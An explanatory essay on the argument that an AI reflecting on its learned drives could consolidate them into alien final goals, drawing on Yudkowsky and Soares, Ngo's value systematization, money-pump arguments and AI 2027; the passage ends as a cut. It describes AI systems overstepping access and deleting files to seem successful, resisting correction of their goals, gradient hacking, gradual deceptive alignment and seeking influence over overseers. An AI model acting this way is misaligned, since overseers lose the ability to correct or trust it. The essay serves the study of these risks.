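# How self-reflection could turn humanlike drives in an AI into alien final goals

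## The argument in outline

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of the worry in that field is about training: developers reward a system for good behaviour, and the system comes out wanting something that merely went along with good behaviour in the cases they rewarded. A different worry is about what happens afterwards. Suppose that training goes fairly well, and that the system comes out with a mixture of tendencies people would recognize in themselves, such as a liking for approval or an interest in new things. If the system is capable enough to think about those tendencies, it may rank them, drop some, rebuild others, and finish with aims that no human would share. ("Wanting" here is shorthand for steering reliably towards something. The argument does not depend on whether the system feels anything.)

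### How training leaves a model with several drives

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They run the network on a batch of examples, compute a single number L, the loss, which measures how bad the outputs were, and work out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce L. Then they move every weight a small step in the direction that helps:

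θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times. They first train a language model to predict human-written text. Later they use reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward for what the model did, such as writing an answer that a human rater liked or a program that passed its tests. Each step then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

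The score depends on the network's outputs, so two networks that behave alike on every training example get the same score, even if different internal processes produce that behaviour. Which of the two the developers get depends on things like the starting weights, the order of the examples and gradient descent's bias towards some solutions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two writers most closely associated with the argument, illustrate the point with two examples in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the first, an AI trained to paint your barn red need not care about red barns. It might instead have picked up preferences for moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, for approving looks from you, or for bright colours. Most likely it has many such preferences, and as long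 as it is in front of your barn, they all lead it to paint the barn red. In the second, evolution "trained" early humans to reproduce, and they did, but when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, hardly anyone tried to.

A *drive* is a learned tendency that pushes behaviour in some situations without being a worked-out goal. Human raters tend to reward answers that please them, which can leave a model with a drive towards approval. Training on long tasks with an automatic check at the end can leave it with a drive to finish the task, or to seem to have finished it. A model that does better on unfamiliar problems when it explores first may acquire something like curiosity, which then keeps pushing it to explore even when there is nothing useful to find.

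The drive to finish tasks already has a plausible counterpart in deployed systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lists things that AI models sometimes do to succeed at difficult work, such as using access keys they should not use, changing settings they were not supposed to change, and deleting files. It tentatively attributes this behavior to a fairly general drive to appear to have performed well, mixed with various narrower bad habits. It acknowledges that this is speculation, but the argument outlined here starts from that kind of mixture.

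Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, sorts the values likely to be in such a mixture early on by what users think of them. Users generally approve of some, such as obedience and honesty. They approve of others, such as curiosity, gaining access to more tools, and forming emotional bonds with people, only in certain contexts. They consistently dislike a third group, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it, but often reward it by mistake. Ngo expects a model with this mixture to behave acceptably at first, because extreme misbehaviour would go against many of its values at once.

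### From drives to goals

The argument is about how a drive, which is less than a goal, becomes one. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake (many writers say "terminal goal"). An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps with another goal. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of someone who likes orange juice and opens a car door in order to drive to the shop and buy some. The juice is a final goal, and opening the car door is an instrumental one.

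Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes the distinction exact. An agent scores each available action *a* by its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is how much the agent likes it. Final goals are in U. Instrumental goals have no separate place in the formula; they fall out of the calculation. If you learn that the juice aisle is empty, P changes, and with it your reasons for driving to the shop, but you like orange juice as much as you did before. An ideal agent of this kind revises its plans all its life and never touches U.

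Human goals are less tidy than a fixed utility function U. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person may drive a certain route only to buy groceries and, after the hundredth trip, feel a twinge at the thought of never driving it again. The route began as a means and came to have some value of its own. People also change their minds about whose suffering matters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be untidy too, in their own ways. A model with a bundle of drives has no clean U to hold fixed, so it can have settled aims only if some process supplies one.

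Here, *consolidation* means the process by which many situation-bound drives become a settled set of final goals, whatever causes it. An agent might bring it about through reflection or self-modification. *Reflection* is an agent's reasoning about its own drives and whether to keep, change or rank them. *Self-modification* is an agent's changing its own weights, code, training or successor, and so possibly its drives. An agent can reflect without being able to modify itself. A man who concludes that he cares too much about praise may well go on caring about it for the rest of his life, because he has no way to turn the feeling down. An AI might be able to change such a drive directly.

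Finally, an *alien goal* is a final goal that humans would neither share nor recognize as a version of their own, even on reflection. An AI that hoards an obscure chemical because it is needed for a cure has an odd instrumental goal, but its final goal is not alien. A moral cause that seems bizarre today is not alien either if people would come to accept it after enough thought.

### The five premises

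With those terms in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Training leaves a model with several drives, each tied to certain situations, and some of them humanlike.
2. A capable agent will revise its drives, to remove conflicts between them and to fill gaps where they give no guidance.
3. The agent's current drives judge the revision, and small differences among them can change the result.
4. The possible results mostly lie far from human values.
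5. The revision happens when people can no longer correct the agent, and the agent then protects the result.

If all five hold, an AI that began with humanlike drives will probably end up with alien final goals, and nobody will be able to change them.

Suppose a model has the three drives described above: approval, finishing tasks and curiosity. In training they seldom conflict, because finishing the job pleases the user and a little exploring helps to finish the job. Suppose the model is then put in charge of a research programme for a year, with few people checking. Its sponsors would be happier with a flattering report than with a finished experiment, so approval and finishing conflict. Nobody has told it how much of the budget it may spend on questions that nobody asked, and curiosity alone does not settle the amount. Eventually the agent adopts some policy on these matters (premise 2),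 and it has only the same three drives to decide with (premise 3). If approval is slightly the stronger, it may come to treat curiosity as a way of impressing people. If curiosity is, it may come to want new information for its own sake and to treat approval as a way of keeping its access to the laboratory. Human curiosity comes mixed with boredom, affection, vanity and a taste for a good story, and this agent's does not, so there is little reason to expect that what fascinates it would fascinate anybody else (premise 4). If by then it is quicker and more capable than its overseers, it has a motive to stop them from altering what it wants and perhaps the ability to do so (premise 5).

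To support the sensitivity claimed in premise 3, Yudkowsky and Soares cite people they know who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought on a particular day when they were five, six or seven. These people tend to say that the thought was not inevitable, and that if something had prevented it that day, it might not have come two days later, or might have mattered less if it had. Yudkowsky and Soares see a newly self-modifying AI as being in a similar position, but with far more options.

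Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is that the outcomes vary widely. Children who start with much the same drives grow into very different adults, most of whom can still live next door to one another. The variation becomes alarming only with premise 4, which is that most of the outcomes lie outside anything humans care about. Because premise 4 includes the word "mostly", the argument is about likelihood, and its proponents do not claim that every outcome is bad. Ngo, for example, counts "benevolence towards other agents" among the values an AI might arrive at. Without premise 5, developers would notice the strange new goal, or at least its effects, and retrain the model. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gives the usual reason to think they will not get the chance. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond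 its training while its good behaviour does not. The second half of premise 5, that the agent protects its new goals, rests on the idea that an agent judges its goals by those same goals and so finds nothing to fix.

### Alien from the start, or alien later

The same people often also make a related argument, that the drives are alien as soon as training ends. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) reconstructs the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the first premise that anything like current techniques will yield AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. If that is true, reflection matters less to the outcome, since a mind that starts out strange and consults itself about what to become will very likely stay strange, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But they also claim, more relevantly here, that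 even if developers manage to plant some small seeds of human values, the AI is liable to rip them out during reflection and self-modification.

Evidence against the first claim isn't necessarily evidence against the second, so it helps to keep them separate. Carlsmith doubts that current models are very alien. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts like honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. When models misbehaved in the tests he reviewed in late 2025, they mostly did so for reasons a human reader could follow. These points amount to something close to premise 1, but they leave open what such a model's motives would turn into.

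A comparison from Ngo fits the later kind of change well. A politician promises during his campaign to govern well, but may think seriously about what he wants to do with power only after he wins. He need not have been lying when he made the promise. Similarly, a model might not consolidate its drives until it meets circumstances unlike those of its training. In that case, no test during training would have found the goal it later adopted, even if the model answered honestly, because the goal did not yet exist.

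### Three routes

Consolidation could come about in at least three ways, and the premises read a little differently for each.

The most mundane route is more gradient descent. Training can continue after a model goes into use. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a company trains a model named Agent-2 almost continuously, and each day's version learns from data that the previous day's version generated. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are known to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models generalize. Ngo thinks that this pressure could replace many values with fewer, broader ones that cover the same cases, a change he calls value systematization. On this route, neither the model nor anyone else deliberates about the change. The agent's current drives judge the revision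 only in the loose sense that the model's present behaviour supplies the material for its next round of training.

Reasoning is another route, and it requires no change to the weights. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines a successor to Anthropic's Claude models that is helpful, honest and "super nice", and that is sorting product reviews for a user. After finishing a subtask, it asks itself why it was doing it, and answers that it was judging the product because the user asked. Usually it will stop there and hand over the results. But it has learned to clarify the purpose of its work, and only a sort of label distinguishes the user's request from the subtasks below it, so one day it may go on to ask why it follows users' requests. Herd lists harmless answers, for instance that its goal, so far as it has one, is to follow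 instructions. He also lists answers such as that harmlessness outranks everything else and implies forcing humans to be safe. Even a limited long-term memory would be enough to carry the conclusion into later work. Here premise 3 is literally true, and if the model reasons in legible text, people might be able to watch it happen.

The remaining route is for the agent to rewrite itself or build its successor. In AI 2027, by the autumn of that year, 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 do an AI company's research at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-3, the older model that helps oversee them, cannot understand the internal language they think in. Agent-4 has many conflicting drives, and its job is to design Agent-5. To make a successor that shares its values, it first has to work out which of its preferences are its real goals and which are urges it would rather not pass on.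 AI 2027 treats this as a philosophical problem as much as a technical one. This route worries people most under premise 5 because the agent both chooses the new goals and installs them. Soares, however, does not think his sharp left turn requires this route, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

The routes can combine. Ngo mentions a model that reasons its way to new values and then behaves in training so that gradient descent builds those values into its weights, which researchers call gradient hacking.

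### Who holds the argument and who disputes it

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Soares, its president, hold the strongest version of the argument and think the outcome is close to inevitable if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with present methods. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, regards value systematization as the most likely way for an AI to acquire dangerously broad goals, but he calls the idea very speculative and doubts that an AI would reach the absurdly simple goals in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios. Herd thinks that bad conclusions are likely by default and calls for experiments. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which describes a model's motives as many learned influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts, and Turner denies that reflection must simplify or distort them.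 In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attacks the comparison with human evolution on which Soares relies. Some critics hold that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do, the reverse of Soares's claim. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both positions, takes the critics' case seriously and still ends mostly pessimistic. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, finds it plausible that powerful AIs will have strange motives but disputes that such motives must lead to catastrophe, because an AI that reliably refuses to go rogue can be safe without wanting what people want.

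## Why an agent with conflicting drives would revise them

Premise 2 is that a capable agent will revise its drives to remove conflicts between them and fill gaps. People live with conflicting drives all their lives, so the premise needs an argument. The usual argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences ends up worse off by its own standards, and that a capable agent will notice this.

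### The money pump

The standard illustration is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955. You are offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). You would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C), because the pay is so much better. But you prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) to C, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and you prefer A to B for the same reason. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean lets you swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You now hold the contract you started with, you are $60 poorer, and the dean is offering you C again.

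If you know what the dean is planning, you can see where the swaps lead and stop partway. Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that also works on people who think ahead. The dean will make up to three offers, and the meeting ends when you accept one. He will first offer to let you keep A for $20. If you refuse, he will offer to swap A for B, and if you refuse that too, he will offer to swap A for C. You reason backwards. You would accept C at the end, since you prefer it to A. Turning down B therefore means getting C, and you prefer B to C, so you would accept B. So refusing to pay the $20 gets you B. You prefer A to B even after paying $20, so you pay for a contract you already had.

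### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent that always maximizes expected utility can't fall into this trap. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit that description. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. An agent's preferences match the maximization of some U if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

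- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when the same chance of some third lottery Z dilutes both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

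The professor violates transitivity, but independence is easier to violate without feeling foolish. You might well prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of winning nothing added to each gamble.

The theorem is about which preferences a utility function can describe. It isn't about exploitation or wasted resources, and it doesn't imply that any actual agent, however clever, satisfies the axioms. It also doesn't restrict which outcomes U ranks highly. An agent that maximizes the number of children cured of malaria and an agent that maximizes the number of paperclips both satisfy all four axioms.

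### An exchange rate between drives

The same kind of loss can arise between two drives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has drives towards honesty and approval, that both can be measured in units, and that their relative strength depends on the situation. In a friendly chat, the model praises a weak essay, giving up 1 unit of honesty for 2 of approval. Later, in a formal report, it admits an error that nobody would have noticed, giving up 3 units of approval for 1 of honesty.

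| | Honesty | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Praising the essay | −1 | +2 |
| Admitting the error | +1 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | −1 |

A model that praises the essay and admits the error loses a unit of approval and gains no honesty overall. Suppose instead that it values a unit of honesty at *r* units of approval in every situation, so that U = *r*H + A, where H is honesty and A is approval. Praising the essay changes U by 2 − *r*, and admitting the error changes it by *r* − 3. These changes add up to −1 for any *r*, so they can't both be positive, and a model with a single exchange rate never does both. If *r* is below 2, it praises the essay and keeps quiet about the error. If *r* is between 2 and 3, it criticizes the essay and keeps quiet about the error. If *r* is above 3, it criticizes the essay and admits the error.

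All of these remove the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. With *r* at 0.01 the model is a flatterer, and with *r* at 1,000 it hardly cares what anyone thinks of it. With *r* below zero it would give something up to deceive people, and it would still be consistent, because consistency restricts the form of a set of values but not its content.

Real institutions face the same problem. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses a case from a 2000 psychology experiment, in which a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy. If a hospital spends a million dollars to save a life in one ward but refuses to spend a hundred thousand to save a life in another, it could save more people on the same budget. That is a good reason to set the same limit on spending per life in every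 ward, but it doesn't help the hospital choose the limit.

### Why a self-improving agent might look for its own inconsistencies

So far this shows that inconsistency can be costly. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that AI systems which can improve themselves will go on to do something about it. (By a "drive" he means a tendency that will appear in almost any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract it, which is a different sense from the one used here.)

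Omohundro argues that a system that improves its own algorithms benefits for the rest of its existence, but a careless change that slightly altered its goals would do damage, by its present standards, for just as long. So before it changes its own code, it has reason to study itself and work out what its goals are, since its developers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a book-loving agent that isn't clear about its goals, takes a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, and ends up burning books. The system also has to settle conflicts between its goals. A machine that plays both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much each is worth to it. Omohundro expects such a system to end up with an explicit utility function, because he thinks an agent without one can lose resources for nothing, like a person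 who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so never stops driving.

Humans have had a long time to fix their conflicting drives and mostly haven't. Omohundro argues that this is because markets and evolution only create pressure to fix weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect its own structure can look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and it has an incentive to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

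He also expects an agent to protect its utility function once it has one, apart from a few odd cases, such as an agent that deters enemies by visibly making itself want revenge. This doesn't count against premise 2, because a model that has never had a rate for trading honesty against approval has no old rate to protect when it chooses one.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Omohundro's step from "no losses" to "a utility function" has drawn more criticism than any other part of his argument. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), points out that for about fifteen years people in AI safety had cited theorems as showing that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. He checked the cited theorems and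 found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley thinks the mistake began with an earlier Omohundro paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which overlooked completeness.

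An agent that has to choose between two things will choose one even if its preferences are incomplete. It can lack a preference between them in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, an extra dollar in one of them will make you prefer it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, an extra dollar with the egg probably won't help. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent with even one is not an expected-utility maximizer.

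Preference gaps also look exploitable. Someone could get you to swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but you end up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg, you won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Keeping the album doesn't go against your preferences, since you don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to it. He proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

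The policy also works for the model with the essay and the error, even if the model has no exchange rate between honesty and approval. Once it has praised the essay, admitting the error would leave it as honest as it began but with one unit less approval, so it keeps quiet. If the error had come up first, the model would have admitted it and then refused to praise the essay. Either way, it avoids the loss without deciding what honesty is worth to it. But its behavior now depends on which situation came first, which is a small example of the sensitivity that premise 3 requires.

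Gustafsson had already argued against agents that stick to plans in this way. Once the egg is gone, he would say, the fact that you could have kept it is a sunk cost, and a rational choice depends only on the options still open. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI needs a prediction of what advanced agents will do, and an agent has every reason to adopt a policy that protects it for free. This seems right to me-

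 at least as a point about prediction. A related complaint, in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, is that someone whose choice at 12:01 depends on what they could have chosen at 11:59 may never lose money to a pump, but isn't steering in a consistent direction either. That matters a good deal to an agent that wants one thing, such as to save as many lives as possible. It matters less to a model with two drives and no agreed direction.

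John Wentworth and David Lorell give a stronger reply in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, by its original preferences, if it commits to filling those gaps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses any trade that would reduce either its honesty or its approval. Tomorrow it will get one of two offers with equal probability: 3 units of approval for 1 of honesty, or 3 units of honesty for 1 of approval. It will refuse whichever comes. If it commits tonight to accepting either, it can expect to gain 1 unit each of honesty and approval (½ × 3 − ½ × 1). From then on it acts like a model with an exchange rate between honesty and approval somewhere between ⅓ and 3.

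Thornley argues that the refusals, rather than the gap, cause the harm, since an agent can leave honesty and approval unranked and still accept both kinds of offer. The dispute is unsettled, but it matters less for premise 2 than it first appears, because the model adopts something new to govern its drives whether it chooses an exchange rate or a rule about options it has turned down. If Thornley is right, though, the result may not be a single utility function.

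### Following the stronger feeling

Another objection is that people manage without revising their values. When two conflict, they go with whichever feels stronger at the time. Ngo replies that a highly capable mind will probably have ways to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. The essay and the error suggest one way a pair of choices can fail to make sense, which is that the agent would have been better off, by its own drives, making neither.

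This only works if the agent counts the honesty it gave up and the honesty it got back as the same thing. A model might care separately about honesty in reports and honesty about essays, in which case it has not returned to where it started. Thornley makes a similar point about an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may not be if it cares about sequences of trades. Gustafsson tries to rule this out by treating outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. That is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and a newly trained model need not share it.

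Hardly anyone runs money pumps. Gustafsson doesn't need them to be common, because in his view whether you are rational can't depend on whom you happen to meet. But a forecast that an agent will revise its drives does require some actual pressure on the agent. Omohundro's point about undiscovered weaknesses supplies some, though only if fixing them doesn't take too many resources, and working out complete preferences over every possible trade would take a great many. However, the model in the example lost its unit of approval during ordinary work, with no one exploiting it. An agent running a research programme for a year would face the same trade-offs repeatedly, and would have good reason to settle those while leaving its attitude to stranger cases as muddled as before.

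Turner's view is close to this. Asked whether an agent made of shards, the context-bound influences of shard theory, would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, he said a wide range of such minds would, and called this a "somewhat mild statement". His example is an agent that cares about dogs and about diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it ends up with fewer of both. It therefore has reason to strike a bargain between its shards, which shard theorists call a values handshake, and settle on a way of deciding that prevents this. But it would choose a utility function as a convenient way to evaluate decisions it expects to face, and wouldn't spend much computation on bizarre situations it doesn't expect. It would also reject any function it could see would lead to a universe full of tiny dog-like and diamond-like squiggles, because that would satisfy neither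 its care for dogs nor its care for diamonds.

The person who had asked was still worried that the agent might pick a bad function by mistake, or that competition might push it to become a more single-minded optimizer before it was ready. Even if it chose well, the function would suit the agent's own drives, in the proportions it has them, and people might still have reason to fear it.

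## Value systematization: replacing many values with a simpler one

Money-pump arguments give an agent a reason to stop trading its drives against each other at a loss, but almost any exchange rate between the drives would achieve that. Ngo's account of value systematization adds a pressure towards simplicity, which leads the agent to replace its values with fewer, broader ones. It may then stop caring about some of the things it used to value.

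In *Value systematization*, Ngo defines the process as an agent learning to see its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. A child does this on a small scale by starting with "don't hit your sister" and "share your sweets" and coming to see both as cases of "be kind". "Be kind" is shorter than a list of household rules and also covers strangers and animals, which weren't on the list.

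Ngo defines a value as a concept that an agent finds desirable for its own sake, such as freedom or respect. He uses "goal" for an outcome that puts a value into practice, such as a successful career, and "strategy" for a way of reaching a goal. He doubts that anyone can sort motivations cleanly into ends and means, so he also uses "goal" for the fuzzy area between them. Values in his sense are therefore close to final goals, although a newly trained model holds most of them only as drives.

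### The parallel with scientific theories

Ngo models value systematization on how scientists replace many beliefs with a simpler one. Einstein's general relativity turned Newton's mechanics into a special case, and mathematicians did the same to Euclid's geometry when they dropped his postulate about parallel lines. Evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as traits that increased fitness. People also systematize beliefs in ordinary life, as when learning a friend's motive makes sense of his odd behaviour. Forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats is a low-level version, though Ngo is mostly interested in the high-level, explicit kind.

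A good theory also corrects the beliefs it incorporates. General relativity and Newton's theory predict slightly different orbits for Mercury, and physicists side with Einstein because astronomers have measured the orbit. Values have no equivalent measurement. If "be kind" implies that you should let your sister win at chess, and you have always thought that people should play to win, you can't settle by observation which to give up.

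When systematizing beliefs, an agent weighs simplicity against fit to the data, but when systematizing values, it weighs simplicity against keeping the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls *conservatism*. He calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values" because they govern how an agent's other values change.

### Simplicity against conservatism

Here is a toy version of the trade-off, with invented numbers. An agent has five rules, which between them settle ten familiar cases. Each rule costs 1 unit of complexity. The agent then notices a single principle, also costing 1 unit, that gives the same answer as the rules in seven of the ten cases. Let λ be the cost to the agent of each old judgement it has to give up, so that a high λ means a conservative agent. Its total cost is

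complexity + λ × (old judgements lost).

The five rules have a penalty of 5. The single principle has a penalty of 1 + 3λ, which is less than 5 when λ is below 4/3. An agent with λ = 1 switches to the principle, which has a penalty of 4, and an agent with λ = 2 keeps its rules, because the principle's penalty would be 7.

The agent might also find a compromise, such as a pair of principles that have a combined complexity of 3 units and preserve nine of the ten judgements.

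| Values | Complexity | Judgements lost | Total cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 5 | 0 | 5 | λ is above 2 |
| Two principles | 3 | 1 | 3 + λ | λ is between 1 and 2 |
| One principle | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3λ | λ is between 1/7 and 1 |
| No values | 0 | 10 | 10λ | λ is below 1/7 |

Most of the range therefore consists of agents that simplify their values only partly or not at all. Ngo's clearest human example of near-complete simplification is utilitarianism, which he thinks appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values.

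The toy model leaves out cases the agent hasn't met yet. λ sets the penalty for changing old judgements, but a principle also applies to cases the old rules didn't cover, and λ doesn't penalize its answers there. Two principles could agree on all ten familiar cases and disagree about what to do with control of a power grid. An agent could therefore be very reluctant to change its old judgements and still end up wanting something nobody expected.

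### What an AI's drives might turn into

*Value systematization* gives six examples of how the mixed values of an early general AI might combine.

| Values after training | Possible broader value |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people; appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
| Curiosity; access to more tools; stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality; coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
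| Obedience; human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting |
| Obedience; appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Getting high reward | Maximizing a certain type of molecular squiggle |

Ngo says that systematization isn't necessarily bad, and counts benevolence and doing what people would ideally want as good outcomes. But a model that does what you would ideally have wanted no longer obeys you for the sake of obeying, and it may reach its own conclusions about what you would ideally have wanted.

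The first row could come about if users reward a model for warm replies and for seeming reliable. In nearly every such conversation, warmth and apparent reliability also give the model more influence over what the user does next. The goal "gain influence" therefore fits the same training cases as the two separate drives. It also applies to people the model has never talked to, such as the officials who regulate it, about whom the two drives give little guidance.

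A commenter found the second row less plausible than the usual story, in which AIs seek power only as a means. Political movements, for instance, want power in order to change something. Ngo replied that the final goals in the usual story are probably related to what training rewarded, and that training is likely to reward curiosity, getting more tools and gathering resources. On his account, an AI might want power for its own sake. This matters for premise 4, because power wanted as a means could serve an end that people share.

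During training, reward is very simple to value, since everything the developers encourage leads to it. But once training stops, "get high reward" has no clear meaning, much as "what evolution would have wanted" is no clear guide to the future of humanity. Ngo therefore expects a reward-seeking model to keep systematizing, towards values that still make sense without reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that a model could instead care about reward only on the condition that its present episode will be used for training. Ngo thinks that condition is too messy to last. A model that is nearly sure it isn't in training would have to ask what it would do if it were, which he compares to asking someone in a surreal dream what they would do if it were all real.

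Systematization could be hard to spot from outside. A model that once valued honesty for its own sake but now values influence will still be honest wherever honesty brings influence. Ngo points out that the model's representation of good behaviour may hardly change, even as the behaviour goes from being an end to being a means. Researchers usually describe deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in order to pursue some other aim later, as either present or absent. On Ngo's account, a model could become deceptively aligned gradually, and the last step might be only a decision to keep behaving as before.

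### How training could favour simpler values

Developers usually strengthen gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions with weight decay. In its basic form, weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so that training minimizes

L(θ) + c·Σθᵢ²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. If two networks fit the training examples equally well, the one with smaller weights now scores better. The formula has the same shape as the toy cost above, with a term for fitting the cases and a term for economy.

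The closest real example Ngo gives of value systematization is *grokking*, in which a network's training loss stops improving, but with further training it gets much better at inputs it has never seen. A network learning to add hours on a clock, for instance, can get every training example right either by memorizing each sum or by learning the rule. The standard explanation is that deep learning's bias toward simple solutions eventually moves the network from something like memorization to something like the rule. Ngo says that if he had to sum up value systematization in a phrase, it would be "grokking values".

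But grokking concerns skills, and in 2023 Ngo did not think anyone had seen an AI systematize even its beliefs at a high level. A commenter replied that successive language models should provide plenty of examples, such as going from adding some two-digit numbers to adding all of them. Neither grokking nor the arithmetic example involves a model's values.

He suggests two other sources of simplicity. If developers reward a model for accurately stating its intentions before it acts, the model may come to favour intentions it can state and justify quickly, and training could then build those intentions into its weights. This could happen without any scheming by the model. For example, it could think through how to balance two goals in a new situation, and gradient descent could then make its conclusion a habit. Developers are also likely to invent new ways of encouraging simplicity.

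Ngo lists several forces on the side of conservatism too:

- Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so by default the way a network represents its values changes slowly.
- Early layers can be harder to change than late ones, because the slopes that training sends backwards through the network may shrink before they get there. If a model's core values are in the early layers, they may survive.
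- Developers may deliberately make models resist large internal changes, since a model whose core parts keep shifting is unreliable.

None of these is a very good measure of conservatism. Even if a model's weights change slowly and most of its goals stay in place, which goals are ends and which are means could still change. Ngo would rather measure simplicity and conservatism in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, but he hasn't worked out how to measure either.

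It is also hard to say which values are simple. Ngo argues that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. "Do what God wants" is a simple instruction to someone who believes in God and a bizarre one to someone who doesn't. A simple value may also need complicated plans, which the agent has to store, so it isn't clear how much simpler the whole system becomes. Ngo is less worried about speed. Working out every decision from one broad principle would be slow, but an agent can save its conclusions and reuse them. An agent with many rules also loses time whenever two of them conflict.

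### The opposite process

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. In his example, a model learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money then gets the same reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Similarly, a person who wants a successful career may come to care mainly about one ambition.

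Both processes simplify a model's values, so they can work together. Suppose a model has ten values and nine of them collapse into one. The tenth now accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, so dropping it is an easy way to simplify further. On Ngo's account, a value might therefore disappear because it didn't fit with the others, regardless of its merits.

Concretization could also undo some of the damage. Suppose a model behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden aim. If that aim hardly ever affects what the model does, a simpler model that just wants to behave well would get the same reward. Ngo suggests that training might therefore prune the hidden aim, and that this might be a constant force pushing models back towards alignment. How much this helps depends on how often the aim guides the model's planning, since the argument applies only to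 an aim that is mostly unused.

### Would it end in molecular squiggles?

The last row of Ngo's table comes from Yudkowsky, who has described scenarios in which an AI fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes of no interest to anyone. Writers used to call such an AI a paperclip maximizer. Ngo describes it as systematization taken to an extreme, and *Value systematization* gives two reasons to doubt that AIs would reach that extreme.

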